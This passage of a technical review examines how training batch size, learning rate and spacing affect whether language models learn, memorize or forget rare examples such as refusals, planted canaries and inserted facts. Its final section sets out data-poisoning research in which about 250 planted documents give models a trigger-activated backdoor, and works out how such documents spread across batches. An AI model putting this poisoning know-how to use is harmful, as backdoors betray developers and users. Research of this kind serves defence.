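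### Smaller batches in imbalanced image data

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about batch size in *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*. They trained image classifiers on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with varying degrees of class imbalance, and compared test accuracy at each batch size with accuracy at batch size 128. Smaller batches gave higher accuracy when the classes were highly imbalanced, even though many of those batches contained no images from the rarest classes. Batch size made little difference when the classes were balanced.

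Their explanation is overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. In a separate check, standard SGD took longer to fit imbalanced data but eventually fitted every training image, including the rare ones. They therefore attribute the differences between training methods to how well the models handle new images, and suggest that the noise in small batches helps models do this.

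This is consistent with the results on rare words. Kunstner and colleagues mostly measured how fast the training loss fell, in runs too short for gradient descent to fit the rare classes. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured accuracy on new images after many passes through a small dataset. A model can learn its rare examples faster with a larger batch and Adam, and still generalize from them less well after many repetitions. Pretraining, where a model sees most text only once or a few times, is closer to the setting Kunstner and colleagues studied, while several epochs of fine-tuning on a few hundred refusals are closer to that of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues.

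The overfitting explanation is also less certain than the accuracy result. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted the learning rate for each batch size. If they kept it fixed, some of the advantage of small batches could come from undertraining at larger batch sizes.

*Background Splitting* (2020) offers a counterexample from image classifiers that must find a few rare categories among many images belonging to none of them. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best at a batch size of 512, well above the usual 64 or 128. Larger batches raised precision (the share of detections that were correct) but lowered recall (the share of rare images that the model found). If refusals followed the same pattern, a model trained with larger batches would wrongly refuse fewer harmless requests but answer more dangerous ones. Averaging the two error rates could hide that change.

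### From rare words to refusals

Unlike refusals, rare words together make up a large share of the data, so neglecting them visibly raises the average loss, while neglecting refusals barely raises it.

Rare words also have a clear target, because the training example gives the exact next word, such as "thulium". Common words outweigh them mainly by being more numerous. Refusal examples, however, conflict with thousands of similarly phrased requests in the same dataset that teach the model to comply.

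Suppose each refusal pushes the model towards refusing with strength 1 along some direction in parameter space, and each ordinary example pushes it the other way with strength 0.02. With 1% refusals, the average push is 0.01 − 0.0198, or about −0.01. Gradient descent moves the model slightly away from refusing. Sign descent turns this small average into a full-sized step away from refusing, and Adam does nearly the same at a large batch size. Muon would also enlarge the average if the direction were one of the patterns in its update. Sign descent, Adam and Muon all rescale the gradient after averaging, so they can amplify a weak signal but cannot recover one that the ordinary examples have cancelled.

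In this example, about 14% of batches of 128 contain enough refusals to reverse the sign, while almost no batches of 8,192 do. The smaller batch size therefore weakens the drift under sign descent but does not reverse it.

If the model already represents dangerous requests differently from ordinary ones, however, ordinary examples have little effect on the directions that only dangerous requests use, and a refusal behaves much more like a rare word. Adam and Muon should help in those directions for the same reason they help with thulium. Plain gradient descent would probably still be slow there, and it failed to learn a faint backdoor in one of the poisoning experiments described later.

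## Planted secrets and repeated passages: memorization at different batch sizes

Privacy researchers study details such as a phone number that appears once in the training data and that nothing else in the data would help a model predict. These are rarer than rare words, which still appear many times in a large training set. The researchers plant such text and measure how well the trained model has memorized it. Three of these studies compare batch sizes, but none used safety data, so their evidence about refusals is indirect.

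### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, inserted sentences such as "The random number is 281265017" into the Penn Treebank text and trained small models to predict it one character at a time. They call the inserted sentence a canary. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so they could ask where the true canary ranked among a billion versions of the sentence, ordered by the probability that the model gave them. If R is the number of possible versions, then

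exposure = log₂ R − log₂ rank.

A canary that ranks first out of a billion has an exposure of about 30, and one that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of about 20. An unmemorized canary would on average rank in the middle of the list, where the exposure is 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. In one of their models, the canary above ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by a single digit.

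Ranking a billion sentences is slow, so they usually estimated the rank by fitting a curve to the model's scores, which is why some reported exposure values exceed 30. In their tests, an attacker could always extract the canary when its exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

### Small recurrent models, batches of 16 to 1,024

For the batch-size test, Carlini and colleagues trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that transformers have since largely replaced. They trained ten models for each combination of five model sizes and seven batch sizes. All models of a given size trained for the same number of epochs and reached nearly the same final loss. The table gives the average exposure for each combination, with model sizes in rows and batch sizes in columns.

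| Model size | B = 16 | B = 32 | B = 64 | B = 128 | B = 256 | B = 512 | B = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 15.7 |
| 100 units | 4.3 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 21.8 | 23.2 |
| 150 units | 6.9 | 14.4 | 19.2 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| 200 units | 9.0 | 14.1 | 18.9 | 32.5 | 28.8 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| 250 units | 6.4 | 14.6 | 21.3 | 35.4 | 31.2 | 26.0 | 24.4 |

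They concluded that larger batches cause significantly more memorization. That is clearly true of the two smallest models, where exposure rose with every increase in batch size. In the smallest, the canary's rank improved from about 300 million to about 19,000. But the two largest models memorized most at a batch size of 128. At larger batch sizes, exposure in the 250-unit model fell from 35.4 to 24.4, a drop in rank from first to about 45th. The table gives only averages, so it is hard to tell how much of that decline is due to chance.

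A canary that appears once in the training set is in exactly one batch per epoch, whatever the batch size. Raising the batch size from 16 to 1,024 divides the number of steps without the canary by 64 and cuts the canary's weight in its own batch from 1/16 to 1/1,024. Under plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, each appearance would move the model only 1/64 as far, so exposure should fall. Carlini and colleagues do not state the learning rate for this test. They may have raised it along with the batch size, or used an optimizer that rescales the gradient, such as Adam.

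### Repeated book passages in a 1-billion-parameter model

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, made a similar comparison with transformers. They mainly studied how recall depends on a passage's position in the text the model reads, but they also trained 1-billion-parameter models at four batch sizes, from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens. Each model saw the same total of about 83 billion tokens, of which 2% came from Project Gutenberg books and the rest from educational web pages. Selected book passages of 8,192 tokens appeared between 1 and 128 times, with 500 passages at each frequency. The share of book text in each batch stayed constant.

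To test recall, Xu and colleagues gave the model part of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. Their score, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts (gaps are allowed), divided by the length of the original. Unrelated texts score about 0.18. Recall rose with batch size, most clearly for passages that the model had seen more than 32 times, where the gap between the smallest and largest batch sizes reached 0.15. That is 75 of the 500 tokens, although they put it at about 90. Models of this size needed about 64 repetitions to reproduce much of any passage, so they recalled little of the rarer passages and batch size could make little difference there.

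Their account of language quality is inconsistent. In the main text they say smaller batches produced more coherent writing, but in the caption of the results figure they say coherence improved with larger batches for rarely repeated passages. Small batches did better on most of their other measurements. From the smallest batch size to the largest, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 18.7 to 22.9, and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 33.4% to 29.5%. The models that recited more were therefore worse language models, unlike in the LSTM experiment.

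The learning rate probably explains much of that decline. Xu and colleagues list only one initial rate for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.0003, alongside the smallest batch size. If they used it for every batch size, the model with the largest batches was undertrained, because it took only 42,501 steps, while the model with the smallest batches took 170,005 steps of about the same size.

### One example per update

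In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They fine-tuned language models on two sets of records that contain secrets. The first set was medical cases, each with an invented patient identifier, and the model learned to give the diagnosis. To test memorization, they removed the case and left only the identifier, so the model could produce the right diagnosis only from memory. The second set was student essays that contained names, phone numbers and similar details. Their score measures how well someone could tell secrets in the training data from unseen ones using the model's probabilities, and runs from 0 (chance) to 1.

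Ustaomeroglu and colleagues usually trained with batches of 16 medical cases or 8 essays. In a separate test, they kept the same learning rate but updated the model after every example. One pass through the medical cases then produced as much memorization as seventy passes with batches of 16, although the model did worse on the task itself. On the essays, one pass produced less memorization than several passes with batches of 8.

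This result does not contradict the other two studies, because the experiment changed how far each example pushes the model. Under plain gradient descent, an example in a batch of one has 16 times the weight it has in a batch of 16. Under Adam, the factor is closer to four when noise dominates, since Adam partly compensates for the larger batch's smaller gradient. Xu and colleagues used Adam and changed the batch size only fourfold. By the calculation in the second section, a fourfold increase at a fixed learning rate would at most halve the push from each appearance of a passage, and would leave it unchanged for parameters that only the passage affects. The larger batch also cut the number of steps between appearances to a quarter.

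The difference between the medical cases and the essays fits this explanation. In the medical set, the loss covered only the diagnosis, which is typically about six tokens long, so the whole update went toward learning the secret. In an essay, the model learns to predict every token, so only a small part of the update goes toward learning a phone number.

### Why larger batches might increase memorization

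A higher learning rate is one possible cause. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found more memorization at higher rates on every dataset. On the medical cases, this held even among models with the same training loss, although the difference was much smaller when they measured each model against another trained at the same rate on different records. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports more memorization at higher learning rates. If Carlini and colleagues raised the rate with the batch size, that could explain much of their result. The learning rate cannot explain Xu and colleagues' result if all their runs used the one rate they list.

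Larger batches also leave fewer steps in which a model can forget. Carlini and colleagues followed a canary through training and saw its exposure jump whenever the model trained on it, then tend to drift down until the next time. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces the forgetting of repeated passages to updates from other data that pull against them. (Forgetting of injected facts comes up in the next section.)

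As a rough illustration, suppose each ordinary step erases 0.1% (an invented figure) of the trace a passage has left in the model. In Xu and colleagues' runs, a passage repeated 128 times appeared about every 1,330 steps at the smallest batch size and every 330 at the largest. About 26% of its trace would survive the gap at the smallest batch size and 72% at the largest. If every appearance adds the same amount, the trace would build up to 1.4 times that amount at the smallest batch size and 3.5 times at the largest. For a passage repeated 32 times, the totals would be 1.0 and 1.4 times. The effect of batch size therefore grows with repetition, as Xu and colleagues found. The share erased per step should rise roughly in proportion to the learning rate, so a developer who quadrupled the learning rate along with the batch size would lose this effect.

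The third possible explanation is gradient noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that the noise in small batches discourages a model from fitting particular texts too closely, though they also suggest that the number of updates may matter more. One reason to doubt the noise explanation is that weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, did not reduce exposure in Carlini and colleagues' experiments, and similar methods did little in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues'. Training with formal privacy guarantees, which a later section covers, did work. Averaging alone also does not weaken a canary relative to the rest of the data, because under plain gradient descent a larger batch shrinks the effects of rare and ordinary examples by the same factor, as in the one-parameter calculation.

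Of the three explanations, forgetting fits Xu and colleagues' result best, but their data cannot rule out noise, because the number of steps and the amount of noise both fell as batch size grew. Adding artificial noise to the gradients of a large-batch run, without changing its steps or learning rate, could separate the two. If noise were the cause, recall should fall towards the small-batch level. The LSTM results do not distinguish between the explanations, and none of them predicts the peak at 128 in the larger models.

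### Memorizing an example and learning from it

Developers add refusals to training data so that the model will decline similar requests, and reciting the examples does not help with that. But memorization can be part of how a model learns from rare cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, counts a label as memorized if the model predicts it after training on the example but probably would not have otherwise. Suppose only one refusal in the training set concerns tampering with an insulin pump. A model that has not memorized it will probably comply with the next request of that kind, while one that has might refuse.

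*SoK* (2023) notes that during training, a useful example of a rare kind is statistically indistinguishable from a mislabelled one. Feldman argues that when data contains many rare kinds of case, a model may therefore have to memorize labels that look useless to come close to the best possible accuracy on new examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new cases that combine several rare features.

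So memorization may be necessary for the single insulin-pump refusal, but it is a poor measure of learning when many refusals follow the same pattern. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) adapted Feldman's definition to whole documents. It scored each document by how much more accurately models predicted it when they had trained on it than when they had not. An unusual text in capital letters scored 0.65, while stock-market reports written to a template scored about 0.04, because the models had learned almost the same text from other reports. A refusal that resembles a thousand others would also score low, however well the model had learned to refuse.

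Ustaomeroglu and colleagues separated learning a rule from memorizing examples. They trained models to give a number for each of many fictional job applicants. Each number was calculated from details in the applicant's file, using a rule that the file did not state. When the rule was a simple lookup, the models learned to apply it to new applicants and had memorized almost nothing when validation loss was lowest. When the rule was too hard, they failed on new applicants and memorized the numbers for the applicants in their training data. No model scored above 0.5 on both memorization and accuracy on new applicants.

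In another of their experiments, 20 records with random answers made up 1% of the training set. Models memorized these records far more than when they trained on the 20 alone. Validation loss kept improving because of the other 99%, so training went on for about ten epochs instead of one. A developer who uses average loss to decide when to stop training may therefore repeat rare examples many more times than necessary, at any batch size.

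*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) is the only one of these comparisons between memorizing and generalizing that also varied the batch size. It continued the pretraining of a 160-million-parameter model on text that assigned invented properties to particular entities. It tested whether the model remembered each property and whether the model extended it to other members of the same category or to other categories. At both batch sizes, 32 and 1,024 sequences, memorization was strongest and extension to other categories was weakest. The paper did not compare the strength of these effects between the two sizes, because it kept the number of injected sequences per batch constant, so their share of the batch was much lower at the larger size.

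## New facts and rare skills inserted into pretraining

The studies in the previous section mostly measured what a model remembered after training. Researchers can also insert new material into a pretraining run at known steps and test the model as it trains. This lets them measure separately how much the model learns from each appearance and how much it forgets before the next one. Batch size affects both. The experiments below used invented facts, search queries and small puzzles rather than safety data, so their evidence about refusals is indirect.

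### Measuring gain and retention

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about fictional subjects, such as a fortieth government of Mars, and put them at the start of sequences of ordinary text. One group of 40 passages appeared ten times unchanged, 100 steps apart. A second group appeared on the same schedule with new wording each time, and a third appeared only once. The models then trained for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text alone.

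For each passage, the researchers tested the model on 15 sentences with the last few words missing. Five were copied from the passage, five reworded a sentence from it, and five could be completed only by combining several facts from the passage. The researchers scored the model by the log probability it assigned to the missing words.

The score does not peak at once, because momentum in AdamW spreads the effect of a batch over later steps. Chang and colleagues therefore define the immediate gain, which they call effectivity, as the rise from just before an insertion to the highest score in the next 50 steps. Retention, or retainability in their terms, is the share of the total gain that is left t steps after the last peak:

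retention = (score after t steps − score before the first insertion) / (score at the last peak − score before the first insertion).

A retention of 1 means that the model has kept all of its gain, and 0 means that it is back where it started. Retention fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of t, the number of steps since the last insertion. In the 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 500 billion tokens, the slope for identical passages and copied sentences was 0.25, so the model lost a quarter of its original gain each time t grew tenfold.

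Scores jumped at each insertion and fell afterwards. Gains could build up over several appearances of a fact only if some of the earlier gain remained at the next appearance. Chang and colleagues therefore infer that there is a longest useful interval between appearances, beyond which a model never learns the fact however long it trains. They estimate this interval by extrapolating the retention line to zero.

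### Batches of 2,048 and 128 sequences

OLMo's normal batch in these runs was 2,048 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens. Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 sequences, or about 262,000 tokens. The smaller batch gave larger immediate gains but faster forgetting. For identical passages and copied sentences at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the slope rose from 0.25 to 0.31, and the extrapolated point of complete forgetting fell from about 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. Chang and colleagues conclude that larger batches help a model retain rare facts.

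However, training with the smaller batch takes 16 times as many steps to get through the same number of tokens. The table converts the paper's extrapolations for this checkpoint into steps.

| Passages | Test sentences | Steps to complete loss, B = 2,048 | Steps to complete loss, B = 128 | Ratio in steps | Ratio in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Copied | 25,000 | 10,800 | 2.3 | 37 |
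| Identical | Reworded | 22,800 | 11,800 | 1.9 | 31 |
| Identical | Combining facts | 49,800 | 11,300 | 4.4 | 71 |
| Reworded | Copied | 55,900 | 10,500 | 5.3 | 85 |
| Reworded | Reworded | 20,800 | 9,400 | 2.2 | 35 |
| Reworded | Combining facts | 180,900 | 7,300 | 25 | 398 |

Most of the 37-fold difference therefore comes from the larger number of steps per token. Across the 18 such comparisons at the three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio in steps ranges from 0.6 to 41, with a median slightly below 5. In two comparisons, both at the earliest checkpoint, the facts lasted for more steps with the small batch.

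Even the ratios in steps probably overstate the difference, because the fitted lines reach complete loss far beyond the 1,500 steps that Chang and colleagues observed. On a logarithmic scale, a small change in slope moves that point a long way. In the first row of the table, the fitted retention after 1,000 steps is 35% with the large batch and 32% with the small one, compared with 34% and 22% in the last row. The advantage of the large batch looks greater for combining facts than for recalling them, which matches the paper's interpretation.

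Some of what remains may come from the learning rate, which Chang and colleagues did not rescale. The square-root rule would have cut it to a quarter for the smaller batch. Their other results suggest that the learning rate matters. At the normal batch size, the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens forgot identical passages more slowly than the earlier checkpoints, and its learning rate was less than half of theirs. When Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, with a batch of 128, the late checkpoint lost that advantage.

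They also reset the optimizer's running averages before the small-batch runs but not before the large-batch ones. The constant-rate runs also help test whether this mattered, because those runs kept the running averages and used a similar learning rate for the 500-billion-token checkpoint (0.00021 against 0.00024). Without the reset, the slopes for identical passages were 0.30, 0.28 and 0.28 on the three kinds of sentence, compared with 0.31, 0.29 and 0.26 with it. So the reset probably had little to do with the faster forgetting.

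A group of 40 inserted passages also makes up 31% of a batch of 128 sequences but only 2% of a batch of 2,048. This difference could explain the larger immediate gains with the smaller batch, and perhaps some of the faster forgetting. At the normal batch size, identical passages produced larger gains than reworded ones, but those gains mostly faded faster, and the final improvement was similar for both. Retention is the fraction of the initial gain that remains, so a model that gains more and loses a larger share of it can still end up with the higher score.

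In the earlier example, 1,000 safety documents were scattered through Instella-MoE's pretraining data, and one appeared about every 420 steps. If they all teach the same principle, that gap is much shorter than any of the longest useful intervals in the table. If each teaches a different fact, each fact appears once in about 420,000 steps, which is longer than any of those intervals. This suggests that the model would retain a principle taught by many documents but mostly forget facts that appear in only one. The comparison is rough because the intervals are extrapolations from another model.

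### The same data in fewer steps

Chang and colleagues kept the number of steps between insertions constant, so their large-batch model trained on 16 times as much ordinary text per inserted passage. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, kept the data constant instead. They trained checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, mixed with passages from the same collection of invented text. Seventy passages appeared in ten wordings each, and 60 appeared once. Training took 1,600 steps at a batch size of 128 and 100 steps at a batch size of 2,048.

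They scored learning as the percentage improvement in log probability on the test sentences. They defined forgetting differently from Chang and colleagues, as the percentage drop on six standard question-answering and common-sense tests, which measure what the model knew before. The table shows their results for the checkpoint halfway through pretraining. The column for learning rate times number of steps roughly indicates how far each run could move the model, since all the runs warmed up and decayed the rate in the same way.

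| Batch size | Learning rate | Steps | Learning rate × steps | Improvement on new facts | Drop on standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.0004 | 100 | 0.04 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 128 | 0.0001 | 1,600 | 0.16 | 23.0% | 3.2% |
| 128 | 0.0004 | 1,600 | 0.64 | 24.8% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 0.001 | 1,600 | 1.6 | 15.7% | 20.3% |

At the same learning rate, the model learned less than a third as much about the new facts with the larger batch, but it also lost less of its old abilities. The large-batch run was probably undertrained, because it took a sixteenth as many steps without a higher learning rate to compensate. Kim and colleagues instead attribute the result to each example's smaller influence on a large batch's update, but the second row of the table suggests the simpler explanation. With the small batch and a quarter of the learning rate, the model lost as little of its old abilities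 as with the large batch and learned about three times as much about the new facts.

The square-root rule would have set the large-batch learning rate at 0.0016, which gives the same product as the second row. Kim and colleagues did not try this rate, and it might not have worked, because the large-batch run damaged the model even at 0.0004. At the final checkpoint, the model's score on the new facts had got 92% worse and its scores on the standard tests had fallen by 45%. Kim and colleagues blame too short a learning-rate warm-up, which lasted only about five of the run's 100 steps. A developer who fine-tunes in very few steps may therefore be unable to raise the learning rate far enough to compensate.

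When *Latent Taxonomies* compared batch sizes, it instead kept the number of inserted sequences per batch constant. Each batch contained four for 5,000 steps, so both models saw the same 20,000 inserted sequences, but these made up 2–4% of the tokens at a batch size of 32 and 0.06–0.13% at 1,024. The model trained with the larger batch gave lower probabilities to the invented properties and was slower to learn which entities belonged together.

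This is roughly what the Adam calculation in the second section implies for a fixed learning rate. If only the inserted facts affect a parameter, four sequences per batch move it equally far at either batch size. If noise from ordinary text dominates the parameter's gradient, they move it about 5.7 (√32) times less in the larger batch. Keeping the number of rare examples per batch constant therefore does not guarantee a constant effect. The next section discusses the same issue for poisoned examples packed into batches.

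### Later training and forgetting

*Latent Taxonomies* also tracked the models after the insertions stopped. At a batch size of 32, the models' recall of the memorized properties and their ability to extend them to related entities both declined within a few hundred steps. In preliminary runs with sparser insertions, the models did not learn even the facts they were trained on.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about forgetting on a much larger scale in *Octen-WebGR*. They trained language models to answer a search query with the identifier of the web page that the user wants. The training data for their largest model contained 1.13 billion pairs of queries and pages, some far more common than others. In experiments with up to 32 million pages, a model's retention of a pair depended on how often and how late in training it had seen the pair, not on how many other pairs it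 held.

The effect of timing suggests that later updates erase what a model learned earlier, so an example near the end of training has an advantage over the same one near the start. Xu and colleagues conclude that scaling up a system like theirs depends as much on scheduling the training as on model size. Their training mixture includes a minimum number of samples for the main page of each navigational query, so that rarely searched pages are not left out.

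### A rare skill at different spacings

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested spacing directly, using small puzzles instead of facts. In one puzzle, 100 random words have a hidden order, and the model sees two of them followed by a label showing whether the first ranks below the second. In the other, each word stands for a number from 0 to 99, and the model must give the word for the sum of two numbers, starting again from 0 after 99. Each puzzle has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers held back half for testing. A model can solve the held-back pairs only by learning the order or the arithmetic.

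The inserted puzzles appeared in the pretraining data of OLMo models with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, at frequencies from roughly 1,000 instances per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned rarer puzzles and did better on both the held-back pairs and those in the training data.

The spacing test inserted N instances of the ordering puzzle every N batches, with N set to 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so all five models saw an average of one instance per batch. The loss on the puzzle was almost the same across small gaps but higher with wider ones. When models of different sizes were trained with 100 instances every 100 batches, the larger models kept more of the improvement from one insertion to the next.

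The same total number of instances therefore did not produce the same amount of learning, but forgetting may not be the only reason. Adam limits how far a parameter can move in one step, so examples that arrive in bursts also have less effect. If only the puzzle affects a parameter, β₂ is 0.95, and there is no momentum, one instance in every batch moves the parameter by 100η over 100 steps, where η is the learning rate. One hundred instances in a single batch, followed by 99 batches with none, move it by only about 4.5η. The effect is weaker where noise from ordinary text determines the size of Adam's steps, as it does for many parameters that the puzzle shares with other data.

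Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence of forgetting in a simplified model, a linear network trained on a mixture of 32 regression tasks. They withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied the missing examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned some of the task at each insertion and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough that later insertions added to what they had learned.

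### Gradient interference

Their explanation is gradient interference, in which updates for one kind of data disturb what the model has learned from another. To measure it in the OLMo models, they calculated the gradient of the ordering puzzle's loss over all 10,000 pairs, which gives the direction in which training on the puzzle would move the model at that point. They then compared this gradient with those of actual batches, using only the first-layer neurons that matter most for the puzzle.

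The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text had an average similarity of 0.00008 to the puzzle's direction, with a spread of ±0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, the average was 0.10 and the spread was ±0.09. Ordinary text therefore barely moved the large model in the puzzle's direction, but it moved the small model that way by amounts that varied widely from batch to batch.

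In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity of the whole batch's gradient to the puzzle's direction was 0.08 (with a spread of 0.02) on steps that contained puzzles, and it usually returned towards zero between insertions. In the small model, the similarity varied so much between batches that the steps with puzzles were hard to pick out.

The positive average similarity in the small model doesn't quite fit this account, because it means that ordinary text was, on average, pushing the model towards the puzzle's solution. Huang and colleagues attribute it to random collisions between the two gradients. If they are right, the harm comes from the swings in similarity. A larger batch would reduce the random part of the ordinary gradient, which should help a rare skill survive. It would not help against ordinary data that consistently pushes against the skill, as requests with compliant answers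 may do to refusals.

The theory behind the experiments also explains why small models have more interference. In the regression model, each task depends on several features. A feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces that task's loss, and a network of width N ends up with the N most useful features. Suppose one feature reduces the loss by 1 unit on a task that makes up 0.1% of the data, so its usefulness is 0.001. Another feature reduces the loss by only 0.002 units on 80% of the data, but its usefulness is 0.0016, so a network with room for only one of them ends up with the second. If a batch of rare examples makes the network learn the rare feature anyway, ordinary updates eventually overwrite it. A wider network already has most of the features that the common tasks depend on, so the gradients from those tasks are small and overwrite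 less.

Batch size does not affect this ranking, because the ranking describes the minimum of the average loss, which is the same for every batch size. In that model, a larger batch does not change whether a network is large enough to hold a rare skill.

Xu and colleagues found that retention did not depend on the number of other pairs, which seems to conflict with this emphasis on capacity. Model size may explain the difference, since the clearest interference in OLMo was in a model with only about 20 million parameters, while the released search models have 0.6 billion and 4 billion. Better retention also does not always mean better generalization. With the same inserted data, the larger models in *Latent Taxonomies* memorized the invented properties faster but were worse at extending them to the right relatives. Extending the properties did not help the models fit that training data, whereas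 the ordering puzzle has one compact rule that fits every example.

### From spacing to batch size

Huang and colleagues used a batch of 1,024 sequences in all their OLMo runs and varied only the spacing. With the same data mixture, a larger batch leaves fewer steps between rare examples, as with the repeated book passages in the previous section. The spacing results suggest this shorter spacing should help, but a larger batch also changes the weight of each example, the number of steps and usually the learning rate.

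A one-neuron model in the same paper makes it possible to work out the combined effect. The neuron can point towards a common task or a rare one, and ordinary steps turn it back towards the common task. If a rare example turns it by a small angle θ₀, the angle after G ordinary steps is about

θ₀ e^(−2ηG),

where η is the learning rate. Forgetting therefore depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. This decline is exponential, while Chang and colleagues found a slower, logarithmic one. A large model could produce the slower curve if it forgets at different rates in different directions.

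Suppose that with a small batch, 10% of a rare example's effect is left when the next one arrives. Making the batch 16 times larger reduces G to a sixteenth of its value. The table shows the results for plain gradient descent once gains and losses have settled into a steady cycle. Levels are in units of the small batch's gain from one appearance.

| Batch and learning-rate rule | Gain from one appearance | Share left at the next | Level just after an appearance | Level just before the next | Average level |
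|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 1 | 10% | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 16 times larger, fixed rate | 0.06 | 87% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 16 times larger, rate scaled with √B | 0.25 | 56% | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 16 times larger, rate scaled with B | 1 | 10% | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

With a fixed learning rate, a larger batch gives smaller gains and slower forgetting, which is the pattern Chang and colleagues found. Scaling the learning rate in proportion to batch size removes this difference. Under Adam, scaling it with the square root of batch size does the same, as long as gradient noise dominates.

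The average level is the same in every row because the average gradient does not depend on the batch size. With a small batch, the model learns and forgets in large swings around that level, so a test of a rare behavior can give very different results depending on when the last example appeared. A large batch with a fixed learning rate keeps the model close to that average level.

But a model reaches the steady cycle only after enough appearances. A single appearance raises the level from zero to 1 with the small batch and to 0.06 with the large batch at a fixed rate. After ten appearances, the large batch is about three quarters of the way to its steady level. Kim and colleagues' run was similarly short, with each passage appearing at most ten times. Pretraining that repeats the same principle thousands of times is much closer to the steady cycle, where batch size should matter less.

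## Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents: count, share and packing

A few hundred documents in a pretraining run are too few to reach the steady cycle described in the previous section. Poisoning experiments test whether so few can still change a model. An attacker plants documents in the training data to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Developers who add safety data also want a few examples to have a large effect, so the results are relevant to refusals. The evidence is indirect, though, because clean data rarely contains the trigger but contains many requests that resemble dangerous ones.

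### Training runs from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models at half and twice that ratio. In each case they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

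The backdoor was a harmless one, meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the share of poisoned data determined success, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500 such documents.

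"Near-constant" is still a loose description, because only three counts of poisoned documents were tested. If the required number had risen from 110 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, the final results would have looked the same. Model size also grew with the data, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of the dilution. The runs with half and twice the data separate the effects of model size and data quantity, but only over a fourfold range of data.

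### How thinly 250 documents spread

Souly and colleagues did not vary or report the overall batch size in these main runs. The effect of batch size on packing, meaning how many poisoned documents share a step, can still be calculated. There were 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, or one per 1.04 billion tokens. The table shows what random mixing would produce at four batch sizes, including the 94.4 million tokens that DeepSeek reports as its maximum.

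| Batch size (tokens) | Steps in the run | Poisoned documents per batch | Steps with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 65,000 | 0.004 | about 250 |
| 64 million | 4,063 | 0.06 | 242 |
| 94.4 million | 2,754 | 0.09 | 239 |
| 1.04 billion | 250 | 1 | 158 |

Even at the largest batch sizes now in use, nearly every poisoned document would be the only one in its training step. Steps with more than one poisoned document would become common only at around a billion tokens per batch, so packing is a remote concern for an attack of this size on pretraining.

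The main result therefore probably concerns isolated documents. If the batches held 4 million tokens, for example, the runs with 250 poisoned documents averaged from 0.17 poisoned documents per batch with the smallest dataset (6 billion tokens) to 0.004 with the largest. In the second section's Adam calculation, with a fixed learning rate, batch size did not change how far isolated examples move a parameter that only they affect. By the same formula, the amount of clean text does not change that distance either.

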